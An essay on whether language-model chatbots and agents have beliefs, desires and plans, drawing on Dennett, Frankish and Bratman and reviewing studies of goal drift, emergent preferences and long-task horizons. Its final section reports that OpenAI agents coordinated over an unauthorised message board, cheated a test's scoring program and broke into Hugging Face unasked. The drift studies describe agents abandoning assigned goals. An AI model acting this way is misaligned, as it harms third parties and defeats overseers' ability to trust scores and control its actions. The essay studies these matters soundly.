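Daniel Dennett proposed a test for having beliefs and desires, and machines can pass it. He distinguished three "stances", or ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics, for example to work out where a ball will land. From the design stance, we assume a thing does what its maker built it to do, so we can expect an alarm clock to ring at seven even if we don't know what is inside it.

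When we take the intentional stance towards something, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its history and what it can perceive, and what it ought to want, given its needs. Then we predict that it will do whatever is rational given those beliefs and desires. For example, we predict that a thirsty deer that can see a pond will walk towards it, unless it has also seen a wolf there.

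Chess computers show why the stance is useful. An opponent can often guess such a machine's next move by supposing that it wants to protect its queen. Nobody could work out the move from the machine's electrical currents, and knowing that it was designed to play chess isn't enough to predict the move either. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if supposing that it has them predicts its behaviour reliably, in many situations, and better than any other feasible method. He added that we should credit a system with no more than the predictions require. We can treat a thermostat as wanting to keep something steady, but not as believing that the room is too hot, because it can't tell a room from a fish tank.

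*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes the intentional stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what a system is really like. Dennett went further in 1987, writing that anything the strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He thought the strategy worked by picking out real patterns in behaviour. His critics object that a robot could behave exactly like a person and have no thoughts, so successful prediction is at most evidence of a mind.

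### A desire to play a game

The philosopher Keith Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, adopts Dennett's test because it gives chatbots the benefit of the doubt. He argues that even by this standard they have a great many beliefs but only one basic desire:

1. To predict what a chatbot will say about a subject, we have to credit it with beliefs about that subject.
2. Beliefs alone don't motivate anything, so we also need a desire that would explain why it answers.
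3. The intentional stance credits a system with the desires it ought to have, given its needs.
4. A chatbot has no needs that informing, advising or warning people would serve.
5. The simplest desire that makes sense of its answers is a desire to play a game in which the moves are suitable replies.

In support of the first step, Frankish describes asking ChatGPT 3.5 about the novelist Balzac. It told him that Balzac had married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was, and where Sally should go if Balzac is her favourite author and she wants to visit the town where he married. ChatGPT answered no, Berdychiv and Berdychiv. Anyone who supposes that it believed Balzac married in Berdychiv could have predicted these answers, though not their wording. Knowing only that developers had built it to hold conversations wouldn't have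 been enough. (In another trial it said Paris, and Frankish accepts that some of its answers are too inconsistent to interpret this way.)

The fourth step relies on the idea that people have needs because they must keep themselves alive, and want to communicate because they can't meet those needs alone. A chatbot gains nothing by telling anyone where Balzac married. A chess computer gains nothing by winning either, so the simplest desire to give it is to play chess.

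Frankish calls the chatbot's equivalent the chat game. It has one player, who receives text from an unknown source and must reply in a way that people would consider cooperative, meaning informative enough, truthful, relevant and clear. The user can change the rules for a session, for example by asking for verse. In his view, a chatbot never asserts, advises or warns, because it only makes moves in this game.

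He also considers whether the game might simply be predicting the next word. To predict the answers about Balzac this way, we would have to credit ChatGPT with detailed beliefs about which word follows which in every sentence. Even then, we could predict no more than we could from knowing how developers had designed and trained it. So on Dennett's test, "it wants to keep up its side of the conversation" describes a chatbot better than "it wants to predict the next word".

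The argument from needs is less convincing. Frankish denies that a chatbot wants to inform people, because it has no need that would explain such a desire, but the same is true of a desire to play the chat game. His conclusion depends instead on simplicity, since he thinks one desire predicts a chatbot's answers as well as a long list of desires would.

To test this, we can look for cases where wanting to inform and wanting to play the game would lead to different behaviour. Suppose Ben nods at Ann's warning and then pours the milk into his tea. Ann will repeat herself or grab the cup, because he seems not to have understood. Someone who only wanted to make a suitable remark would have no reason to do either, having already made one. But a chatbot can't see the tea. If Ben types that he is about to drink it, the chatbot will probably warn him again, but so would a good player of the game.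 For a system that only chats, it is hard to justify preferring another reading to Frankish's simpler one.

People also spend a lot of time exchanging suitable remarks, and Frankish concedes that if we looked only at what they say, we might interpret them as playing the chat game too. But what they say is connected to much of their other behaviour. Ann also pours away her own tea, sniffs the next bottle and buys more milk. We could predict all of this from a desire that nobody should drink sour milk, but none of it from a desire to play a conversational game.

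### Agents that do more than talk

Many language models now run inside agents, programs that let them search the web, edit files and run code. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that break a job into parts, write code across several files, test it and try something else when a plan fails. Agents often write a list of steps and then follow it.

One of these agents might report, "The test fails because the date is in the American format," then change the format, rerun the test and stop when it passes. Its report would fit what it does next, much as Ann's warning fits with pouring away her tea. A desire to give suitable replies wouldn't explain why the agent edited that file and no other.

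Frankish also argued that people act on the sentences they accept, while language models just shuffle sentences around without using the results for anything further. If a woman accepts that she should avoid monosodium glutamate and that a brand of crackers contains it, she avoids the crackers. His description of language models was fair to the chatbots he had in mind, but agents weaken this contrast too, since the agent's sentence about the date led it to change a file.

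He could reply by widening the game so that fixing a fault in a program counts as a move. But then wanting to play well and wanting to fix the fault would predict almost the same behaviour, so calling it a game would make little difference. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) gives a better reason for caution: a system doesn't become more of an agent just because it can do more things. A program that deletes old files every night also acts on the world. For its actions to make it more of an agent, they would have to serve a commitment that also rules out other things it might do.

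Agents may even have a use for communication. Suppose an agent has to send a parcel and asks the user, "Which address should I use?" If it asks only when the address isn't in its files, and then uses the answer, we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it wants to know the address, as we would with a courier. Its question would then serve a purpose beyond being a suitable thing to say, though Grice's account of meaning would also require the agent to intend the user to recognise what it wants.

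Freire and colleagues report a dispute about whether language models have communicative intentions. Carlos Montemayor argued that GPT-3 had none because it lacked goals that communication could serve and couldn't take part in a joint activity. Attah has replied that models may have such intentions in a weak sense, which depends on "degrees of freedom within a system of choices". Freire and colleagues doubt that a rich range of possible outputs is enough. They seem right, since a machine that picked words at random would have a rich range of outputs but no aim. The agent with the parcel has a better claim to having communicative intentions because its question depends on what the job requires.

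### What a plan adds to a desire

Ann can want to go swimming on Thursday evening and also want to go to the cinema then. Having both desires isn't irrational, but she can't sensibly intend to do both if she knows that the two plans clash. Bratman (1987) built his theory of plans around such differences between desires and intentions. He treats intentions as parts of larger plans and explains them by their role in a person's thinking, instead of reducing them to beliefs and desires.

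In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives two reasons why people don't decide everything at the last moment. Thinking takes time, which people may not have when they need to act, and they have to coordinate with others and with their own later activities. His example is a plan to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The intention settles that he will go but not how he will get to the airport, so he has to find a means that fits his other plans. He can't take an afternoon limousine because he is meeting an old friend then. He weighs speed and convenience against cost only after narrowing his options to a taxi or a bus after the meeting. If he decides to take a taxi at six, he will normally try to get one at six.

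People also tend not to reconsider an intention once they have formed it. Suppose someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert, and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than he expected. If he reconsidered, he might prefer the concert. But if the concert would be better by only £5 and reconsidering would take £10 worth of time and trouble (to use invented figures), he should stay at the theatre. People can't make this calculation every time, because it would use up the time it was supposed to save, so Bratman thinks they mostly rely on habit. It can therefore be reasonable for people to carry out a plan that they wouldn't choose if they reconsidered it.

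Davidson compared an intention to an interim report on what currently seems best, which no longer binds anyone once the facts change. Bratman thinks this leaves out the commitment that an intention involves. He still thinks a person must reconsider a plan when he learns that his flight has been cancelled, or when changing the plan is obviously worth the trouble.

A plan in a language model's text has some of the stability that Bratman describes if training has taught the model to follow such plans unless something relevant changes. The model still works out every token from the text so far, but it can do this without reconsidering the plan, just as a walker can work out where to put her foot at every step without reconsidering the walk.

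### "I'll phone the dentist on Thursday"

Ann says this on Monday because she has toothache. She looks up the number, keeps Thursday morning free and sticks to the plan even when the tooth hurts a little less on Wednesday. On Thursday morning she phones. If the tooth had fallen out on Tuesday, she might have dropped the plan, or phoned sooner.

Now suppose a user mentions his toothache to a chatbot that has no memory between conversations and no access to a phone, and it prints the same sentence. The program running the model stops when the answer is finished, and nothing restarts it on Thursday. The conversation doesn't change the model's weights. Even if the model had a state about phoning a dentist while it wrote the sentence, that state is gone by Tuesday, so it can't rule anything out or prompt a search for the number.

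If the user returns to the conversation on Thursday, the sentence will be in the model's input again. The model may apologise for not having phoned, but it can do so only because he came back. In John Searle's theory of speech acts, a promise is defective if the speaker can't do what she promises. *Empty Commitments* (2026) applies this idea to agents built on language models, whose abilities depend on how somebody has set them up. The chatbot's promise is clearly defective. (It could still intend to end a line with "rabbit", which requires a state that lasts only until the end of the line.)

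An agent with stored notes and a scheduler can do much more. On Monday it saves a note to phone the dentist on Thursday at nine, finds the number, and sets the scheduler to start the model at that time. On Tuesday the user asks it to arrange a work call for Thursday at nine. The agent reads its notes, sees the clash and suggests ten instead. On Thursday the scheduler starts the model with the note in its input, and the agent phones the dentist.

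The agent thus fits the call around other plans, looks for means and acts when the time comes. Whether its plan is stable in the right way depends on how engineers built it. With a simple timer, the agent might phone even if the user wrote on Wednesday that the tooth was out. If the model instead decides from scratch on Thursday whether to phone, the note only records an earlier assessment and does not settle the matter. *Proactive AI* (2026) describes a design between these extremes for messages that a chatbot will send later. The system stores each message with occasions for reconsidering it, and has rules for what to do when something new happens and when a message falls due.

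In 1992, Bratman suggested that designers of artificial planners could choose whichever general rule for reconsidering plans works best in the long run, even if it sometimes makes the machine stick to a plan that is obviously no longer worth following. A person who thinks about her own reasons can't sensibly stick to such a plan, because she would be following a habit for its benefits while seeing that it brings none this time. An agent that phones because its timer went off doesn't face this problem. An agent is more like Ann if it reads the note, notices that phoning is now pointless and could decide against it.

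Nothing in this example requires the commitment to be inside the model, since most of it is in a file. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) looks for commitments in a model's own internal states, using three tests drawn from Bratman's work. The state has to form before the action begins, guide the same action in different circumstances and last while the model carries it out. In the experiments, inserting such a state into a separate run with a different request could already bring out the model's future action. This would be closer to Ann's having the plan in mind than to her having it in a diary, although people use diaries too. (How long models hold on to goals is something that researchers can measure.)

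Bratman's theory also depends on desires. On his view, a plan gives someone reasons to take particular steps only because planning in general helps her get what she rationally wants. Ann wants the pain to stop. The agent has a plan, but the user has the toothache, so the plan seems to get its point from what the user wants.

### Why the evidence on agents is inconclusive

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether models have desires and intentions. They don't think it matters much that most models act only by producing text. Some models already control robot arms, and a person whose whole life took place in text could still have beliefs and desires.

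One sign of planning they mention comes from a study by Mei and colleagues, in which models played a game where one player proposes how to split some money and a second player accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. An early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had already played as the second player. This may be a sign of planning, but a model could also have learned to do this from text about fairness. The behaviour of coding agents is stronger evidence, because their tasks take many steps and the agents have to change their plans when something goes wrong.

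Goldstein and Levinstein see complications even for coding agents. The user sets the agent's goal, so the desire we attribute to the agent may only repeat the user's instruction. The agent also starts each session with no memory of the last. Post-training seems to produce shallow tendencies, which depend on how a request is worded, rather than settled values. The training text, post-training, the developer's standing instructions and the user's request all shape what an agent does, and there is no clear ranking among them that would yield a single set of goals.

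These complications aren't equally serious. An accountant may file a tax return only because her boss told her to, but she still intends to file it. A goal from outside can guide a plan as well as one's own can, though it may be weak evidence of what the agent wants for itself. Some agents now keep notes from one session to the next, so the lack of memory no longer applies to all of them.

The patchwork of influences is a bigger problem. It is related to instability, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious difficulty. A slight change in the wording of a question can lead a model to behave very differently. If Ann warned Ben about the milk when he said "Shall I have some?" but not when he said "Might I have some?", we would doubt that she cared whether he drank it.

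They suggest two replies. Each session might be a separate agent, so that a model playing chess today wants to win and a model writing poetry tomorrow has no interest in chess. Or the model might have one stable goal across all sessions, such as pleasing the user, in which case it sometimes says what it doesn't believe. But almost any answer might please somebody, so the second reply is useful only if it predicts which answer a given user will get, or if researchers can find out independently what the model believed when it said something else.

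For the same reason, Goldstein and Levinstein think the question will be easier to settle for people who identify beliefs with internal states than for those who judge by behaviour. Researchers can examine everything that happens inside a model, but their evidence about its behaviour is much more limited than the evidence we have about other people's.

### Having something to lose

If the agent fails to phone the dentist, the user's tooth keeps hurting, but nothing gets worse for the agent. Pezzulo's group hold that living things have a sense of mattering because their bodies can fail, and Frankish traces people's desires to the needs of a self-sustaining organism. On these views, a system with nothing at stake can't have a real desire, however much it plans.

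But people often want things that are unrelated to their own survival. A ninety-year-old woman may plant an oak for the people who will live in her village in a century. Someone who ties desire to life can reply that her mind developed as part of a body that needed food and company, and that her wish for the oak grew out of those needs. On this view, the ability to desire came from the needs of a living body, but a particular desire may serve no need.

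Dennett's test is even easier to pass. In his account, a creature's needs help us guess what it wants, as the deer's thirst does. When a system has no needs, we can still look at what its behaviour tends to bring about. If an agent tries a second and a third way to reach the dentist after the first fails, we can predict what it does by assuming it wants to get through, whatever happens to it afterwards. By this standard, if a model has no needs, we can't guess its desires in advance, but it may still have some.

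The objection is stronger if it concerns what is good or bad for the model. A system can have a goal, in the sense that it steers towards a result, without benefiting from reaching it. Giving the system a body wouldn't obviously change this. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery is low, and if it fails, it stops until somebody charges it. If that doesn't give it a real stake in the outcome, a real stake must require either the kind of self-maintenance that keeps an organism alive or the ability to feel something about the outcome. A robot that repaired itself would meet the first requirement even if it felt nothing, and a computer that could suffer would meet the second without having a body.

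### Playing a part

An actor who says on stage "I'll phone the dentist on Thursday" doesn't intend to phone anyone. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, propose understanding chatbots in a similar way. This lets us describe a chatbot's output in terms of beliefs and desires without supposing that it has a human mind.

They add that a chatbot is more like an improviser than an actor who has studied a part, because it doesn't start with one well-defined character. At each point in a conversation it maintains what they call a superposition, a probability distribution over all the characters who would fit what it has printed so far. If asked for the name of its childhood dentist, it might produce a man called Patel in one continuation and a woman called Jones in another. A random draw selects the continuation, and the later text stays consistent with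 it.

Freire and colleagues take up this idea and recommend treating a chatbot's conversation as pretend play. This works well for its talk about childhoods and holidays, but less well when its words lead to real actions. If someone improvising the part of a secretary really looks up the number, moves the work call and gets the patient an appointment, knowing that she is only playing a secretary no longer helps us much in judging whether she planned to phone.

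The superposition of characters also shrinks as the text grows. A few lines by an unknown speaker fit many characters, but a long record of notes, appointments and instructions fits far fewer, and those that remain may all act the same way, for example by phoning the dentist. Post-training narrows the range further by favouring one sort of helpful assistant. This reply is limited because a change in wording can still bring out a different character, which is the instability that worries Goldstein and Levinstein. They suggest that each session has its own beliefs and desires. This keeps much of the role-play description, but the many characters would then be short-lived agents rather than roles whose beliefs and desires nobody really has.

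### Who would hold the intention?

In the sentence "The model intends to phone", "the model" could refer to several things. Frankish, in a footnote, sets aside the abstract model that the name "GPT-4" stands for, because something abstract can't cause anything. He settles on a physical copy running on a server, but says there may be a case for counting each chat session as a separate agent.

The weights are a poor candidate for what holds an intention. The same weights may be in use in thousands of conversations at once, with a promise to phone a dentist in one and a cancelled appointment in another, and none of these conversations changes them. A single session is a better candidate for short-lived intentions. If the agent asks for an address and uses the answer a minute later, everything relevant happens within one session.

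However, a plan made on Monday for Thursday outlasts the session. If every session is a separate agent, one agent made the plan and another carried it out, like a night nurse following the day nurse's instructions. A character is a pattern in what the system says and does, so even if the same polite assistant appears on both days, something has to keep that pattern going in between.

Suppose a company replaces the model with a newer one on Wednesday night. The new model reads the note on Thursday morning and phones the dentist, so the plan has survived a complete change of weights. If someone had deleted the note and kept the old model, the plan would have been lost. But the note can't do anything on its own. If anything intends to phone, the best candidate seems to be the whole arrangement of model, notes and scheduler.

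Crediting an arrangement with an intention may sound less odd if an intention is not a mental state, as some philosophers hold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Thompson regards intending to do something as already being on the way to doing it, even if hardly anything has happened yet. On this view, nobody needs to find the intention in one particular part of the system. But Thompson requires the progress to be towards doing something intentionally, which rules out a letter on its way to Leeds in the post. So even on his view, we have to ask whether the arrangement acts for reasons.

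### What would have to be added

The positions differ a good deal in what they would require of a system before it could speak or plan for reasons of its own:

- **Dennett** requires behaviour that beliefs and desires predict better than any other practical method does. He makes no demands about what is inside.
- **Frankish** would start with social robots that have their own needs and goals, teach them to understand others, and add language later.
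- **Montemayor** requires goals that communication would serve and the ability to take part in joint activities. Attah's weaker standard may require nothing new, though Attah thinks models still lack people's agency over language itself.
- **Bratman's theory** requires a commitment that lasts until it is time to act, fits with other plans, prompts a search for means and doesn't give way at every change. A chatbot would need at least a memory and something to start it at the right time.
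- **Goldstein and Levinstein** want evidence that a model's goals stay the same when the wording of a request changes, and a better understanding of how its internal states guide what it does.
- **Those who tie desire to life** require a body that the system has to keep going. Others would ask for feelings instead.
- **The role-play account** implies that there would have to be a lasting speaker behind the characters, with aims that don't change with the part.

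## Tests of behaviour over time: whether models hold on to aims

Researchers can test from behaviour alone whether an agent keeps to an aim until the work is done, as Bratman's theory requires of a plan, and whether its preferences stay the same when the question changes. The results are hard to interpret because an agent usually has its instructions in its input at every step. A man who can't remember what he came to buy can still shop if he rereads his list in every aisle. Until somebody takes the list away, he will behave much like someone who remembers what she needs.

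### Ability and effort

An agent may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, navigate mazes on a square grid one move at a time. It chose worse moves when the grid was larger or had more walls, as one would expect if it was trying and found the task hard. Rotating the maze, mirroring it or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a preference for one direction.

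The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In another set of mazes, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The agent collected that key 67% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same mazes without a key (71.4% of runs against 75.5%).

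Psychologists use a similar change to tell habits from actions that serve a goal. They make the result of an action worthless and see whether the action stops. Someone who goes to the fridge for milk purely out of habit will open it even when she knows it is empty. By this standard the agent was mostly acting for the goal, since it left the useless key alone in 83% of runs when there was no door. It also seems to have had a habit of going after keys, perhaps from text about games, where a key nearly always opens something. But the agent could read the instruction to reach the goal throughout, so the test can distinguish an aim from a habit but not from obedience.

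Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, built ability into the measure itself. In simplified notation, they define goal-directedness as

$$GD = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}} - R_{\text{random}}},$$

where $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average score on a task, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the score from acting at random, and $R_{\text{able}}$ is the score the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower. Random choices give 15 cm on average, the model's abilities would allow 18 cm, and it builds 16.5 cm (all invented figures). Its goal-directedness is 1.5/3 = 0.5. A clumsy model that does its best scores 1.

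In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, chosen from a set of up to five. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement was typically off by about 10%. To estimate $R_{\text{able}}$, the researchers first asked each model to find the height of just one block, then calculated how tall its towers would be if it measured every block that accurately.

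Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and then didn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, though not to the level its abilities allowed. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

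These models are old now, but their ranking may matter more than their scores. It was roughly the same across different tasks, including one that counted how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Everitt and his co-authors take this to suggest that goal-directedness is a property of the model and not just of the task. A trained habit could produce the same ranking, however. As the researchers acknowledge, developers may train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and a model with that habit would cut corners on every task. A test could distinguish the two explanations by varying how much accuracy matters. If a tower counts only when it is the tallest possible, a goal-directed model should measure more often than when any decent tower will do, while a model with a fixed habit of measuring once would do so in both cases.

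### Distraction and pressure

Tests of goal drift give an agent an aim and then try to wear it down. In Menon, Saebo and colleagues' *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), the agent runs an imaginary hedge fund and has instructions to maximise profit. Emails and news reports keep urging it to help the environment instead, and no share serves both purposes. The researchers score drift in each round as

$$D = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{A - M}{T},$$

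where $A$ is the money in shares that fit the assigned goal, $M$ is the money in shares that go against it, and $T$ is the total budget. A fund with 80 of its 100 million in profitable shares and 20 million in green ones has a drift of 0.2.

Over 30 rounds, GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, drifted a good deal. The newer models, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, hardly drifted. The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30 rounds, and let them continue. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before acting usually recognised the right goal but had trouble getting back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered reliably.

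The instruction to maximise profit was in the input the whole time, but a record of somebody acting against it changed the models' behaviour. A human manager who took over a badly invested fund would normally read her instructions and sell the shares that didn't fit them. The models did better in a second simulation, where the agent had to put insured patients first in a hospital queue. Nearly all the models went back to following their instructions in that simulation, so the effect of a bad record depends on the setting.

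Arike, Donoway and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025), an earlier study with the same simulated fund, investigated why agents drift. Its agents had to first pursue profit as a means to their main goal, cutting emissions, and then switch to that goal. GPT-4o-mini had trouble switching after 16 rounds of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet could still switch after 64 rounds, or more than 90,000 tokens.

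The instruction's distance doesn't seem to explain most of the drift, though Arike and colleagues first suspected that it did. When they replaced the profit-seeking rounds with a single filler message of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the agent's past responses with nonsense, agents did worse the more nonsense there was. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour. The researchers say this evidence is only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it weren't statistically significant.

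Their other results give some support to both of the less flattering explanations. Adding a few sentences to the instructions to tell the agent that profit was its only goal greatly reduced drift, so its behaviour depended a lot on the wording of the text. Emails were most persuasive when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, the qualities developers train assistants to have.

One of Menon and colleagues' experiments comes close to removing the written goal that an agent can consult. An agent pursued profit for 15 rounds. The researchers then edited its original instructions, without announcing the change, so that its goal appeared to have been cutting emissions from the start. They left the record of its trades unchanged. The GPT and Gemini models and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted the new goal at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude consistently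 kept pursuing profit.

Copying from the record explains why Qwen and Claude seemed to keep an aim after the text stating it was gone. Their input still included 15 rounds of profit-seeking trades, and Qwen had also copied another model's mistakes when given a record of them. The models that switched at once were good at following instructions, but that isn't evidence of a lasting aim either, since the man with the shopping list also buys whatever is on the current list.

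A better test would delete the instruction and then change the situation so that pursuing the aim and copying past actions lead to different choices. Suppose an agent has bought oil shares for 15 rounds because they made the most money. The researchers remove every mention of profit but leave the list of trades. Then oil shares start to lose money and solar shares start to make it. An agent that still aims at profit will buy solar shares, while one that copies its past trades will buy oil. The agent might work out its earlier aim from the trades, but people sometimes recover a forgotten purpose this way too.

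Deleting the trades as well would make the test too harsh. A model's weights don't change during a task, so the deletion would leave no trace of an aim the model acquired during it. A person who forgot all of Monday would also lose the plans she made that day.

### Preferences that nobody assigned

In drift tests, the experimenter supplies the aim. Other researchers look for preferences that a model was not told to have, by asking it to choose between pairs of outcomes thousands of times. If the choices are consistent, the researchers can place the outcomes on a single scale from worst to best, which economists call a utility function.

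Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested the preferences of seven models with freely available weights. One set of questions asked which of two people a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. No ranking of the three fits these choices. Random variation will produce a few such cycles, but Chawla and colleagues found more inconsistency than random variation around one ranking could explain, even when they kept the wording and the order of the options fixed.

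They suggest that a model's answers come from several rankings, each consistent in itself. Suppose a model uses each of these rankings a third of the time:

- A over B over C
- B over C over A
- C over A over B

A model that uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often will choose A over B two times in three, B over C two times in three, and C over A two times in three, although no single ranking contains a cycle. This fits the role-play account well, since each ranking could belong to a different character. Explaining DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices about the runaway car took the equivalent of nearly five rankings, while one was enough for Gemma 4 31B. Explaining Gemma's choices about which joke was funnier took about three. But the models were also inconsistent about which of two cities had more people. That question doesn't involve values, so some of the inconsistency may have come from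 uncertainty rather than competing preferences.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had come to the very different conclusion that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". They had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot". In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples contained a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A single scale also predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. When asked questions with no fixed options, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the item they ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

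Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. Chawla and colleagues used fairly small models and looked for more than cycles. If a model chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, then on the kind of scale Mazeika's group used, with ordinary random noise, it should choose A over C at least 90% of the time. A model that chose A over C only 70% of the time would fail Chawla's test without producing a cycle.

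Critics have also objected that models' choices depend on how the question is worded or presented. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) gives the example of a model that ranked a circle above a square and a square above a triangle, then reordered those three when a star was added to the list. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, question whether the cultural values that models express in surveys belong to the model or result from the survey's design. Mazeika and colleagues asked every question with the options in both orders and combined the answers. This removes the bias from option order, but a model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent between the options, although it had ignored the question.

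Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, report that the preferences Mazeika's group measured persisted when the questions were rephrased or translated into seven languages. They therefore varied the task during which the models were asked to choose. Five models made over 1.2 million choices, either with no context or while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. In the country comparisons, about 80% of choices stayed the same when the two options swapped places. Changing the task affected the choices far more than rewording did.

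The broad order of outcomes stayed the same across these changes of task, but the finer details changed. For example, the preferences imply how many lives in one region a model treats as equal to one life in another, and these rates changed by a median factor of 2.47. When the models ranked countries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task, with significant changes in 33 of 60 comparisons, while the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, had 15. This is the opposite of what we would expect if values became firmer as models became more capable.

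These experiments partly measure how a model adapts its answers to the reader. That does not refute Mazeika's conclusion, because people also write differently for a newspaper and for a teacher, and still have values. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) studies judgements that are openly about somebody else. To take an invented example, if a model predicts that a person would pay £300 for a sofa and £200 for an armchair, it should also predict that she would want £100 to swap the sofa for the armchair. Ford and colleagues found that no single utility function faithfully summarises such answers. A model that is inconsistent about other people's wishes could still have firm wishes of its own, although they would be hard to detect with this method.

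Even perfectly consistent preferences wouldn't show that a model wants anything. A model that had read enough about what people value could rank outcomes as consistently as it ranks cities by population, without caring about either. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that larger models have similar preferences because their training data overlaps. Stated preferences would be better evidence of aims if a model acted on them without being asked, even when that meant doing its assigned task less well. For example, if a model always says it would rather save a forest than a museum, researchers could give it a long, unrelated task in which it comes across a chance to protect a forest by doing the task slightly less well. Asking a model which painting it would save from a fire is a weaker test, because the model is told to choose and its choice doesn't interfere with any other task.

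### Tasks that take people hours

Models have become much better at staying on a long task. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this with the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. Researchers time human experts on many tasks, mostly in software and research, and then see which tasks a model completes. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take people two hours, more often on shorter tasks and less often on longer ones. The model itself may take much less time than people do. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024.

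The test now has too few long tasks to measure the best models well. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks in January, only 31 of them took people eight hours or longer. If a model succeeds on most of these, few tasks remain to show where it would start to fail, so its horizon has to be estimated by extending a curve beyond the data.

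Estimates of how long the tasks take people are also uncertain. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this could lower the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, with a plausible range from no reduction to 60%. The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. A January note by METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen, partly because models interpret images poorly.

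A model with a long horizon can do many steps in a useful order, notice what has gone wrong and return to the job. We expect this of someone with an aim, and a system that produced plausible next steps without regard to the result would soon fail. But the instructions usually remain available, and developers train models on long tasks with automatic scoring. A model that rereads its task and applies well-trained routines could therefore have the same horizon as one that keeps an aim in mind. Researchers could better distinguish the two by deleting the task description halfway through and changing the files so that finishing the job required a step that neither the notes nor the earlier work suggested.

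Researchers can also test a model by giving it instructions that conflict with its scoring. If it is only following instructions, it should keep to them even when another action would score better.

### An objective outside the instructions

In July 2026, many of the agents OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had asked them to. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating, and published their findings in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

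Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, although each was supposed to be working separately. Within four hours they found a general way to cheat on the test, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 700 agents took part in the attack, and METR inferred that their motive was to understand how the scoring program worked.

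This behaviour is harder to explain by instructions than anything in the simulated hedge fund. The agents pursued their project for days, worked out how to carry it out and divided up the work, and the project went against what OpenAI wanted. If we take Dennett's intentional stance, we can predict much of this behaviour by supposing that the agents want to know how the scorer works, but supposing that they want to do what they were told predicts it badly.

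Stored text may still explain a good deal. An agent that opened the message board found a description of a project its colleagues were already working on, so the objective was in its input, much as GPT-4o-mini's drift was in the input of the models that took over its fund. The messages didn't lead every agent to join, since at least one read what another was doing, called it malicious and refused. But perhaps only a few agents had to think of the objective for hundreds to adopt it.

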